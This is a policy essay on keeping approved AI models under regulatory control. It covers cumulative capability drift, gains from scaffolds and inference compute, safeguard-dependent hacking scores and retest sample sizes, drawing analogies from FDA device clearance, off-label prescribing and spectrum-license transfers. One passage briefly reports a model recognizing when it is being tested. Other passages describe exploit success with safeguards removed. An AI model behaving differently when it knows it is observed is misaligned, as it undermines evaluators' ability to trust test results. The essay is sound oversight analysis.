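Sorting changes one at a time has a flaw that even honest companies can run into. Suppose a regulator requires review of any update that makes a model more than 5 percent better at a dangerous task, by whatever test it uses to measure capability. The company releases eight updates, each of which makes the model 3 percent better than the one before. No update reaches the limit. But the gains multiply:

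1.03^8 ≈ 1.27

The eighth version is about 27 percent better than the one the regulator approved, and nobody has reviewed any of the changes. If the regulator had compared each update with the approved version instead, the second update would have brought the total improvement to 6.1 percent and triggered a review.

The FDA's main route for clearing medical devices, known as 510(k) after a section of the law, shows how long such a chain can become. A company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA may have cleared that predicate by comparing it with an even older device. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical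 trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed repeat surgery. A long chain doesn't prove that a device is dangerous, since plenty of safe devices have one too. But each comparison covers only the difference between a device and its predicate, and the total difference across the chain may be much greater.

Nuclear operators face a similar problem. They compare each new change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so a series of minimal increases in accident risk could add up to a large increase, although the plant's fixed design limits would still apply.

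Congress dealt with part of the problem when it authorized predetermined change plans. If a company changes a device under its plan, a 510(k) applicant who uses that device as a predicate must compare the new product with the version the FDA cleared before those changes. Otherwise, the applicant could compare its product with a version that includes a year of planned updates, even though the FDA had made no new decision about that version.

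This protection is limited, though, because once the FDA clears the updated device in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate. In that review, the agency looks at how the device currently performs but does not intend to re-examine whether changes made properly under the plan were adequate. The baseline can therefore move forward without any official having assessed the total change from the first version.

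An AI regulator should compare each update with the version before it, to catch sudden changes, and with the last version that officials examined in full, to catch gradual changes that add up. Fibresolve's update had to pass similar checks, in which its makers compared it with the previous version and with the original targets. When the total change becomes large enough, the regulator reviews the whole model again, and the version it approves becomes the new baseline. If the baseline stayed fixed, a model that had improved for good reasons would soon need a full review for every small update.

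Fixed limits make this easier. Tern 2's filters must block at least 97 percent of dangerous requests however many times Larkfield updates them, so that requirement cannot weaken gradually from version to version. Apart from limits on tools and reasoning, the permit has no similar upper limit on what the model can do. The second comparison is most needed for detecting slow growth in capability.

The regulator would also have to make Larkfield keep a working copy of the approved version, including its filters and settings. Developers keep replacing their tests with harder ones, and a score on January's test cannot be compared with a score on a different test in October. With the old version, an inspector can run the October test on both.

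## Measuring whether an approved model has become more capable

October's test compares the two versions of Tern 2 fairly only if both get the same tools, instructions and computing time. The same weights can score much higher with better tools or instructions, or with more computing time, so a regulator needs to know what changed between the tests as well as how much the scores differ.

A model can do more after approval for four main reasons. Its developer can train it further. The developer or a customer can improve the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up its work and prompts it to try again. Users can let the model spend more computing time on each task. The developer can also weaken the safeguards or give more people access, which makes the model's existing abilities more widely available. Of these changes, only further training would alter the digital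 fingerprint that Larkfield's permit records.

### Gains with the weights held fixed

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better scaffold can improve a coding agent. They started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and gave it only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent then repeatedly rewrote its own software, and the researchers tested each new version on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 percent of the problems, up from 20 percent, with the same weights. The improvements were fairly mundane, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

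The researchers deliberately started with a very simple agent, which left many easy improvements to make. They also used the benchmark to choose the best version, so some of the gain could have been specific to those problems. But the agent also improved on Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, scoring 28.9 percent against the original's 14.2. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished scaffold, it solved 59.5 percent of 200 SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 percent in the original scaffold. A newly approved model may therefore score about three times as high in a scaffold that already exists.

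Zhang and colleagues did all this from outside Anthropic, using the company's model through its servers, so none of it would have appeared in Anthropic's own record of changes.

Extra computing time can have a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same scaffold and far higher token limits than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though that figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points.

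These models could submit many answers, and the researchers counted a question as solved if any answer was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Unlike a student in an exam, someone attacking a computer gets this kind of feedback, because the attack either works or fails.

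That may be why the gains in hacking are so large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a measure called the 80 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly a projection, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at only about $10.

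Tern 2's limit of 100,000 tokens of reasoning per request would do little about this. McFadyen and colleagues allowed only 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call, but the scaffold kept calling the model until the total reached millions. A regulator should therefore test a model with as much computing time as a determined user could afford.

Better scaffolds may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares results for the same models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on programming problems ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. The narrower range may mean that stronger models need less help, but they also had less room to improve on this test.

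But newer models still gain a lot from tools on some tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 100 questions about complicated professional documents. With programming tools and a way to crop images, it met 87.6 percent of the grading criteria, compared with 72.7 percent without them. On a test of rebuilding computer programs, five copies working together scored 7.9 points higher than a single copy, but also used more tokens.

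### One model with two sets of safeguards

Safeguards can make a bigger difference than any of these improvements. One example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model. In one test, Anthropic gave its models crashes found in the Firefox browser and asked them to develop working attacks, with some of the browser's defenses removed. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous leading public model.

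When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and did not publish separate hacking scores for it. If that is right, the same weights would succeed about 9 percent of the time for the public and 88 percent for the selected partners. The 9 percent figure depends on the filters working. They flagged 407 of 410 runs in another hacking test, but that test did not examine deliberate attempts to evade them.

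An approval that covered only the model's weights would therefore let Anthropic give every Fable 5 user the abilities of Mythos 5. It would also cover a third version, with the biology filters removed and the cyber filters still on, that Anthropic planned at launch for selected biology researchers.

Fable 5's safeguards also changed several times after its release. Within two days, Anthropic changed how the model handled requests for help building frontier models, because its original approach had been "the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). It later retrained its biology filter to let through more harmless requests. Fable 5 had new safeguards when it returned in July after a government order had taken it off the market, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

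These safeguards make test scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers ranked Fable 5 at or near the top when they counted the answers Opus 4.8 gave in its place, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures. With a single score, a regulator could mistake a looser filter for a more capable model. The regulator should test the model with the safeguards off to see what the weights can do, and with them on to see what users can get.

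### Why a compute rule can miss a large gain

A model can improve without much further training, so counting the computing power used for that training can fail to show when the model needs a new review, even though this method looks simpler. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect.

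Suppose a developer trains a model with C FLOP and then improves it in some way, such as by adding a tool. Without the improvement, a similar model would need C′ FLOP of training to reach the same score. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much on this test as a fivefold increase in training would have. The same improvement might not help at all on another test. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with translation. C′ is also usually an estimate, because developers rarely train the larger model just to measure it.

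Now suppose Larkfield trained Tern 2 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and after approval trains it further on computer security problems with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The addition is small:

(4 × 10^24) / (2 × 10^26) = 0.02, or 2 percent

But if the compute-equivalent gain on a hacking test is 5, Larkfield would have needed 10^27 FLOP to get the same score through ordinary training. That is 8 × 10^26 more than it originally used, or 200 times what the further training took.

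A compute rule would not detect this gain because it measures only the 2 percent increase in training compute. EU guidelines, for example, use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute for companies that modify someone else's model. A one-third rule for Tern 2 would require a review only after about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, and Larkfield used 6 percent of that amount. Updates of this size would trigger a review at the seventeenth if the rule added them up, but never if it counted each one separately.

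A training-compute threshold of 1 percent would catch Larkfield's update, along with many harmless ones. But no such threshold could catch the improvement Zhang and colleagues found, because they did no further training.

### What should trigger a new review

A regulator could instead reopen an approval when a test score rises, or when the developer changes the model's tools or who can use it. Each trigger would miss some gains in capability.

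| Trigger | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | Cheap training with a large effect, better scaffolds and more computing time per task | Expensive training that adds no dangerous ability, such as teaching the model another language |
| Higher test scores | Abilities that the test doesn't cover, and wider access to existing ones | Luck, or training on leaked test questions |
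| New tools or wider access | Further training, and scaffolds that customers build themselves | New tools that make little difference |

One advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore ask for a review before the improved model exists, whereas test scores are available only afterwards.

Test scores are closest to what the regulator cares about, but they depend heavily on the test conditions. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. A regulator that used the smaller limit could miss a dangerous ability. A test can also become too easy. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all the longest tasks in its main set of hacking tests, so it could not say precisely how much harder a task they could complete.

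A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates, but thought this was unlikely to have undermined the company's overall conclusions about the model's behavior.

Developers can easily report a change of tools, but its effect is hard to predict. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small scaffold change that raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, but had small and mixed effects on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line.

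In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as the weights. They point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a developer can rewrite the scaffold between assessments without anyone examining it. They suspect that better scaffolds can keep extending what a fixed model can do, up to some ceiling. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it, and nobody yet knows where that ceiling is.

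Their advice is sensible but covers only scaffolds that an auditor can see. Customers can build their own, so the regulator also needs to retest the model on a fixed schedule, using the best public scaffolds available at the time. Between those dates, added compute, new tools or a weaker filter should trigger a test, and the score should determine whether the model needs a full review. No test of the model can measure wider access, so if Larkfield wanted to give 5,000 organizations the access that its permit allows for 50, the regulator would have to review that decision even if every score stayed the same.

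### How many tasks a retest needs

A test also needs enough tasks to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Suppose the approved version of Tern 2 solves about half the tasks in a hacking test, and the regulator wants to know whether an updated version solves more.

Statisticians usually set two error rates before such a test. With a 5 percent significance level, the test wrongly reports a difference 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. With 80 percent power, it detects a real rise of the chosen size 80 percent of the time. If each version gets its own set of independent tasks, the number of tasks per version is roughly:

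n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

Here d is the rise the regulator wants to detect, written as a fraction. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single result when success is near 50 percent, and the factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both versions' scores.

Detecting a 5-point rise takes roughly 1,570 test items, while detecting a 10-point rise takes about 390. Halving the rise that the regulator wants to detect makes the test four times as large.

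Many tests are much smaller than this. McFadyen and colleagues used five main test sets, none with more than 100 tasks. They ran each task several times, which helps, but five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five tasks, because the model tends to fail a hard task every time. If the regulator gave each version 100 separate tasks, it would detect a real 5-point rise only about one time in ten.

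The regulator can manage with fewer tasks by giving both versions the same ones. This is called a paired test. Tasks that both versions solve, or that both fail, provide no evidence about which is better, so only the tasks with different results count. If q is the share of tasks with different results, the formula becomes:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²

Suppose the update solves tasks that the approved version failed in 10 percent of all cases, and fails tasks that the approved version solved in 5 percent. The score has risen by 5 percentage points and the results differ on 15 percent of tasks, so the regulator needs about 470 tasks instead of 1,570. Pairing reduces the number needed because the same tasks tend to be hard for both versions. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on half the tasks and the formula would give 1,570 again.

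At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, running 470 tasks once on both versions would cost about $9,400 in computing, a modest sum for a frontier developer. Writing hundreds of difficult tasks and keeping them secret would probably be a bigger problem. Large sets do exist, such as CyberGym, whose 1,507 tasks Anthropic uses to test whether models can reproduce known software flaws.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. At a 5 percent significance level, an unchanged model has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to improve and the same chance of appearing to get worse. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false improvement is about 26 percent. Before starting a full review, the regulator could repeat the test with new tasks.

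A developer that wants to avoid a review would have the opposite incentive, because a small test will usually find no significant change. Suppose Larkfield gives each version 100 separate tasks and the score rises from 50 to 52 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 16, so the result is compatible with a large improvement. The regulator should therefore make Larkfield show that any rise is smaller than the permitted limit. If the limit were 10 points, Larkfield would have to run a larger test or accept a review.

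## Limiting new uses: what off-label prescribing shows

People can find new uses for an AI model while its test scores stay the same. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because doctors can prescribe the same drug for a different disease. American law mostly lets doctors do this but restricts which uses the manufacturer may promote.

### Who controls the uses of a drug

A drug's approved labeling lists the diseases it treats, the doses, the warnings and the kinds of patient it suits. Any other use is off-label. For example, a doctor prescribes off-label when she gives a child a drug that the manufacturer tested only in adults, or keeps a patient for years on a treatment that the manufacturer tested for eight weeks.

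Off-label prescribing is legal because the FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors and pharmacies, according to *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress. A licensed physician may therefore prescribe an approved drug for almost any purpose. In *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, the FDA reminds patients that it has not found the drug safe and effective for unapproved uses.

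A manufacturer has much less freedom than a doctor. It breaks the law if it distributes a drug that it intends for an unapproved use, and the government can prove that intent from the company's advertisements or sales visits to doctors. For example, the FDA has approved gabapentin for epileptic seizures and nerve pain after shingles. A doctor may prescribe it for hot flashes, but a manufacturer that advertised it for hot flashes would risk prosecution. Under a rule that the FDA clarified in 2021, a manufacturer is not considered to intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the drug for that use.

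The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) gives two reasons for reviewing each use in advance. A drug shown to be safe and effective for one use may not be for another, and later penalties do not protect patients who have already taken it. Anderljung and colleagues made much the same argument for licensing AI.

### How common off-label use is, and how well supported

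*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a nationally representative survey from 2001 to match 160 common drugs with the diagnoses they were prescribed for. About 21 percent of uses, or roughly 150 million that year, were off-label, and 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support. For psychiatric drugs, the figure was 96 percent, according to a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality.

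These data are now 25 years old. "Little or no support" means only that the researchers found no good evidence in a standard drug reference work, so some of those treatments may have worked.

The newest national estimates of off-label prescribing come from *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025), which covers 1.6 million prescriptions for 46,770 people between 2016 and 2021. About 44 percent of prescriptions were off-label when the label was compared with the condition the patient had linked to the prescription. The share fell to 25 percent when a prescription counted as on-label if the patient had any condition on the label. Under this looser definition, an antidepressant taken for sleep counts as on-label if the patient also has depression.

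Both figures depend on how people reported their own health to interviewers, and people tend to underreport mental illness. Other credible estimates range from 12 to 38 percent, according to Bodie. So even in medicine, where a professional has a reason for every prescription, nobody knows the rate of off-label use very precisely.

Physicians in a national survey correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time (American Medical News, 2009). Some doctors therefore probably prescribe off-label without knowing it.

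The best evidence on harm comes from *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016), which followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec whose electronic records could include the reason for each treatment. Adverse drug events occurred at a rate of 19.7 per 10,000 patient-months with off-label use, compared with 12.5 with on-label use. After adjustment for other differences, the off-label rate was 44 percent higher.

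But the risk depended on the strength of the evidence for the use. For off-label uses without strong scientific support, the adjusted rate of adverse drug events was 54 percent higher than for on-label use. For well-supported ones it was only 10 percent higher, and the confidence interval ran from 12 percent lower to 38 percent higher, so there may have been no difference. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* notes that patients who get drugs off-label may be more vulnerable to begin with, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a regulator should probably worry more about whether anyone has tested a use than about whether it is on the label.

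### Why regulators tolerate it, and what that costs

A strict ban on off-label prescribing would hurt many patients, particularly those with cancer. Bodie describes a 2018 study showing that cancer drug labels had fallen behind medical practice. It compared the labels of 43 cancer drugs with the uses in an expert reference work that Medicare relies on. The experts accepted 451 uses, of which 56 percent were off-label, and the researchers classed 91 percent of those off-label uses as well accepted.

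Children would suffer as well, because researchers have historically kept them out of drug trials. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites a large study in which 62 percent of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population* cites a study of newborns in intensive care in Ireland in which 94 percent of prescriptions were off-label. A rare disease may have no approved drug and too few patients for a manufacturer to find a trial worthwhile.

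The case for limiting off-label prescribing rests partly on treatments that seemed sensible but turned out to be harmful. Doctors once prescribed hormone replacement therapy off-label to prevent heart disease, until a randomized trial found that it increased heart disease and breast cancer. Many older people took low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, but a later trial found that it increased major bleeding and had no overall benefit.

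The other part is about incentives. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) examines trazodone, which the FDA approved for depression in 1981. Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85 percent of them for other conditions, mostly insomnia. The off-label prescriptions cost $247 million that year. A trial of the kind the FDA requires for approval typically costs about $19 million.

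Experts disagree about whether trazodone helps people sleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, but two systematic reviews concluded that it works. No manufacturer has much reason to pay for a trial that might settle the question. The drug is generic, so a good result would also help competitors, and a bad one could eliminate most of the drug's sales.

Trazodone is an extreme case because it is old, cheap and very widely used. A company with a patented drug has more to gain from a new approval. But Bodie points out that even that company may not seek one if doctors already prescribe the drug for the new use.

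Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that society should expect good evidence about an off-label use once spending on that use exceeds the cost of a credible trial. Someone other than the manufacturer may have to pay for that trial. The National Institutes of Health, for example, funded a trial of the cancer drug Avastin for an eye disease that doctors were already using it to treat.

China requires more justification from doctors. Its 2021 Physician Law allows off-label prescribing only if there is medical evidence for it, the patient consents and no better treatment is available. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30 percent of inpatient prescriptions in early 2021 to 9 percent a year later. This before-and-after comparison covers a single department, so other changes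 at the hospital could explain some of the fall. Still, it suggests that a regulator can require evidence from doctors without banning new uses.

### Policing what the manufacturer promotes

In the United States, companies have faced the main penalties. In 2010 AstraZeneca paid $520 million to settle federal claims, which it denied, that it had promoted its antipsychotic Seroquel for unapproved uses. ITIF's *How Off-Label Use of Medicines Drives Health Care Use and Disability* (2023) cites this payment when discussing what reduces off-label use. In 2018 AstraZeneca also settled with Texas, which had accused it of promoting Seroquel for children when the label covered adults.

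Half a billion dollars sounds like a strong deterrent, but AstraZeneca's worldwide sales of Seroquel in 2009 were almost $4.9 billion.

It is also unclear how much limits on promotion reduce off-label use. ITIF, a think tank, describes a study of academic medical centers that restricted visits by drug salespeople. Off-label use of the promoted drugs fell, but on-label use fell about twice as much. Off-label use of drugs that salespeople had not promoted rose by 35 percent. ITIF notes that the study did not check whether these centers had unusually high off-label use to begin with.

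Some off-label uses continue long after promotion stops because they have become habits among doctors. Gabapentin's original manufacturer pleaded guilty to promoting it illegally in 2004, yet Drug Topics' *Gabapentin Rises to Fifth Most Prescribed Medication in Community Pharmacy* (2025) reports that it had risen to fifth place in the United States by 2024. In Radley and colleagues' data, 83 percent of gabapentin use was off-label.

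### Free speech and the 2025 guidance

The Constitution limits this approach too. In 2002 the FDA approved Orphan Medical's drug Xyrem for people with narcolepsy who suffer sudden muscle weakness. Community Catalyst's *Say Anything* puts this small market at between 20,000 and 50,000 people in the United States. In 2005 the government recorded Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for the company, recommending the drug to physicians for other conditions. A jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug, a misdemeanor.

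In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit threw out a conviction for off-label drug promotion by two votes to one. The majority ruled that the government cannot prosecute drug companies or their representatives for "speech promoting the lawful, off-label use of an FDA-approved drug" (quoted in Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down Criminal Conviction for Off-Label Drug Promotion*, 2012). The majority saw little sense in keeping truthful information about a use from doctors who may legally prescribe the drug for it.

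Judge Livingston, in dissent, treated Caronia's words as evidence of the use the company intended for the drug. She also argued that companies would have little incentive to seek approval for new uses if they could freely promote them without it. That objection seems right as policy, and the trazodone figures support it, but it does not settle the constitutional question.

The ruling does not protect false or misleading claims, and it binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Another appeals court, the First Circuit, largely sided with the FDA in *United States v. Facteau* in 2023, a decision discussed in Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). How far the government can restrict off-label promotion therefore depends partly on where it prosecutes.

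The FDA's 2025 guidance describes how companies can tell doctors about unapproved uses with less legal risk. A company may send doctors published studies, treatment guidelines or textbook chapters, and add its own presentation of them. The studies should be scientifically sound. The company should disclose that the FDA has not approved the use, describe serious risks, name any authors it paid and mention sound studies that reached conflicting conclusions. If it does all this, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication alone as proof of a new intended use.

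McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products* notes that gifts, jingles and celebrity endorsements fall outside this protection. The FDA estimated that 747 drug companies might each send about 30 of these communications a year, more than 22,000 in total. It published the guidance in January 2025 as "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office still had to review the disclosures.

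### Restricting who can get a drug

The FDA also controls the distribution of some dangerous drugs. It can require the manufacturer to run a safety program called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The strictest programs require doctors and pharmacies to be certified, or allow patients to get the drug only after a test or under supervision.

One example is Xyrem, whose active ingredient is a form of GHB, a powerful sedative that can dangerously slow breathing and that criminals have used to drug people. Midpage's *United States v. Caronia* notes that Xyrem carried the FDA's most prominent type of warning and that a single pharmacy supplied every patient in the country. Under the later REMS, a doctor must be certified and enroll each patient, and a certified pharmacy may ship the drug only to enrolled patients. An uncertified doctor therefore cannot prescribe it through an ordinary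 drugstore, and the pharmacy has a record of everyone who received it.

But Xyrem was also the drug that Caronia was promoting off-label. Central distribution let the company track each bottle, but doctors could still prescribe the drug for other diseases. A restricted program can limit who gets a drug without limiting what it is used for.

People may also be able to get a similar product without the same restrictions. In 2019 the FDA approved esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other treatment, for use only in certified clinics and doctors' offices. Ketamine, a closely related anesthetic, has no such restriction, and clinics give it to people with depression off-label by intravenous drip. Even if the FDA supervises esketamine very carefully, it has little control over these clinics.

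### Whether an AI deployer is like a physician

The American system lets doctors prescribe off-label because it relies on their judgment. A doctor has years of training and a license that the state can take away. *Off-Label Use*, from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, explains that the legal standard is what similarly trained practitioners would do, whatever the manufacturer recommends. The doctor also knows the patient's diagnosis and can stop the treatment if it goes badly.

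In AI, the deployer comes closest to this role, since it chooses the use. Some deployers fit the role well, such as a hospital that uses Larkfield's Tern 2 to summarize records. The hospital still owes its patients competent care, and its doctors can lose their licenses. A regulator could reasonably let the hospital try new uses, perhaps with a version of the Chinese rule that requires it to keep evidence for each use.

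Few deployers resemble prescribing doctors. A furniture shop needs no license or training to add a shopping assistant built on Tern 2, and AI deployers have no established profession whose normal practice a court could use as a standard. If a customer asks the assistant about mixing two medicines, the shop may never find out. Someone who uses Tern 2 directly has no intermediary. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap by placing extra duties on some deployers who change a system's purpose.

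Training deployers well would solve only part of the problem. The risks of an off-label drug fall mainly on the patient, who can ask questions and refuse it. But a person who uses a model to break into a company's computers puts strangers at risk, and a deployer's duty of care toward the user does not protect them.

Off-label prescribing should also make regulators cautious about relying on professional judgment. Doctors have more training than almost any deployer, yet most of the off-label use that Radley and colleagues counted lacked good evidence.

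### What an AI developer can see and refuse

Once a drug reaches the pharmacy, the company that makes it usually cannot track how it is used. The company cannot tell whether a patient is taking gabapentin for seizures or, off-label, for hot flashes, and it cannot prevent the off-label use. This is one reason the law focuses on how companies promote drugs.

A developer that hosts its own AI model can block a use as it happens, so direct limits on use are far more practical for hosted AI than for drugs.

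Larkfield still cannot see some things, such as whether a customer has permission to test a piece of software. A user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces, and a deployer can pass along a question without explaining what it will do with the answer. Close monitoring also means reading private conversations, which many hospitals and law firms would refuse to allow. If Larkfield published the weights, it would know even less about how its model was used than a drug company knows about its drug, because anyone could copy the weights and there would be no equivalent of a pharmacy to record who received them.

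Restricted distribution therefore works well for hosted models. Level 2 of Larkfield's permit already works like a REMS, because only verified organizations get the model without its cyber filter. It improves on Xyrem's program by limiting uses as well as users, though Larkfield would need to ask for proof that an organization is authorized to test a system and to check a sample of its work. The ketamine problem also applies, because Larkfield's restrictions will mostly inconvenience its own customers if a freely downloadable model can do the same hacking work.

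Promotion limits are less useful. They could stop Larkfield from advertising Tern 2 as a way to check medicine doses before the company has any evidence that it is safe for this. People would then trust the model less for that purpose, which would probably prevent some harm. But promotion limits would do little to stop criminals from using a coding model for hacking, because they can think of that use without an advertisement.

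A ban on truthful promotion could also conflict with the reasoning in *Caronia*, because Larkfield's permit allows ordinary customers most lawful uses. The regulator would have a stronger legal position if it punished misleading claims and required tests before Larkfield launched a medication assistant or another product for a sensitive purpose.

Kadiyala and colleagues' test for when evidence is due may be the most useful idea to borrow. Suppose Tern 2 handles 200 million conversations a month and 3 percent of them, or 6 million, concern medicine doses, a use that nobody reviewed. The permit could require Larkfield to test any sensitive use that passes 1 million conversations a month and send the regulator the results within 60 days. Customers could keep using the model in the meantime, unless early results showed serious harm.

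Testing whether the model gives correct doses would cost far less than a $19 million drug trial, so Larkfield would have a weaker excuse for not doing it. But finding out whether months of conversations with Tern 2 help or harm people with depression might require a trial much like those for drugs.

This rule would give Larkfield a reason not to find out what its customers were doing. The regulator would therefore have to choose the sensitive categories itself and make Larkfield count the uses in each, using methods that report totals without exposing individual conversations.

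## Controlling transfers: what the resale of spectrum licenses shows

Larkfield's duty to count sensitive uses binds only Larkfield. If it sells Tern 2, or another company buys Larkfield, the regulator needs to know who now runs the model and whether that company would have received the permit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses most private uses of radio frequencies in the United States, has decades of experience with this problem. Companies regularly sell each other these licenses, sometimes for billions of dollars.

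### A license is permission, not ownership

Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, so the government decides who may use which frequencies, where and how. The Communications Act of 1934 provides for the use of spectrum, meaning a range of frequencies, "but not the ownership thereof", though phone companies often talk about "owning" it. A license lasts for a limited time and gives the holder no right to the frequencies after that. The FCC usually renews licenses whose holders have followed the rules, which is why buyers pay so much for them.

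Section 310(d) of the act forbids anyone to transfer a license "or any rights thereunder" without the FCC's consent. The FCC must first find that the transfer serves the public interest. The rule also applies when someone buys the company that holds the license, and when the transfer is involuntary, such as when a trustee takes over a bankrupt company.

The FCC has to treat the buyer of a license as if it were applying for the license directly, so the seller's good record doesn't help the buyer. But the U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions* bars the agency from considering whether another buyer would serve the public better. Companies can also reorganize without much trouble, because the Code does not require the usual 30-day wait after public notice for transfers that do not substantially change ownership or control.

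### Sales and leases under the 2003 rules

For 40 years, section 310(d) made it hard to rent out unused frequencies. Under its 1963 *Intermountain Microwave* decision, the FCC determined who really controlled a license by asking who ran the equipment each day, set policy, hired and fired the staff, paid the bills and received the profits. A company that leased its frequencies to another would fail most of these tests, so the lease needed approval as a transfer of control.

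The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) introduced an easier test of control for leases, over one commissioner's dissent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *De facto control standard for spectrum leasing arrangements* (2013), a license holder keeps control if it acts as a "spectrum manager", which includes remaining fully responsible for the lessee's compliance and handling the necessary dealings with the FCC. The FCC's *Long-term de facto transfer leasing arrangements* (2019) lets a holder give up this role and pass practical control to the lessee while keeping the license in law.

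| Arrangement | What the FCC requires first | Who answers for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full assignment (sale of the license) | Consent | The buyer, for what it does after the sale |
| Lease in which the holder keeps control | Notice | Mainly the holder, though the FCC can also act against the lessee |
| Lease that hands control over | Consent, through a faster procedure | Mainly the lessee. The holder answers for its own violations, and for ongoing or egregious ones by the lessee that it knew or should have known about |

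The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contractual requirements applicable to spectrum leasing arrangements* also requires every lease to let the license holder or the FCC end it if the lessee breaks the rules.

A license holder can avoid prior FCC review of the other company only if it remains responsible for what that company does.

### Repaying a small-business discount

The FCC auctions many licenses and gives small businesses a discount, called a bidding credit, so that they can compete with national carriers. A small business could buy a license at the discount and resell it to one of those carriers for an easy profit, so the FCC makes the seller repay some or all of the discount if it sells within five years to a company that would not have qualified.

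The repayment is 100 percent of the discount in the first two years, 75 percent in the third, 50 percent in the fourth and 25 percent in the fifth, plus interest. Suppose a small company bids $40 million and gets a 25 percent discount, so it pays $30 million. In the third year it sells the license to a national carrier:

repayment = 0.75 × $10 million = $7.5 million, plus interest

If the company waits until the sixth year to sell, it keeps the whole $10 million. It also keeps any increase in the license's value, no matter when it sells.

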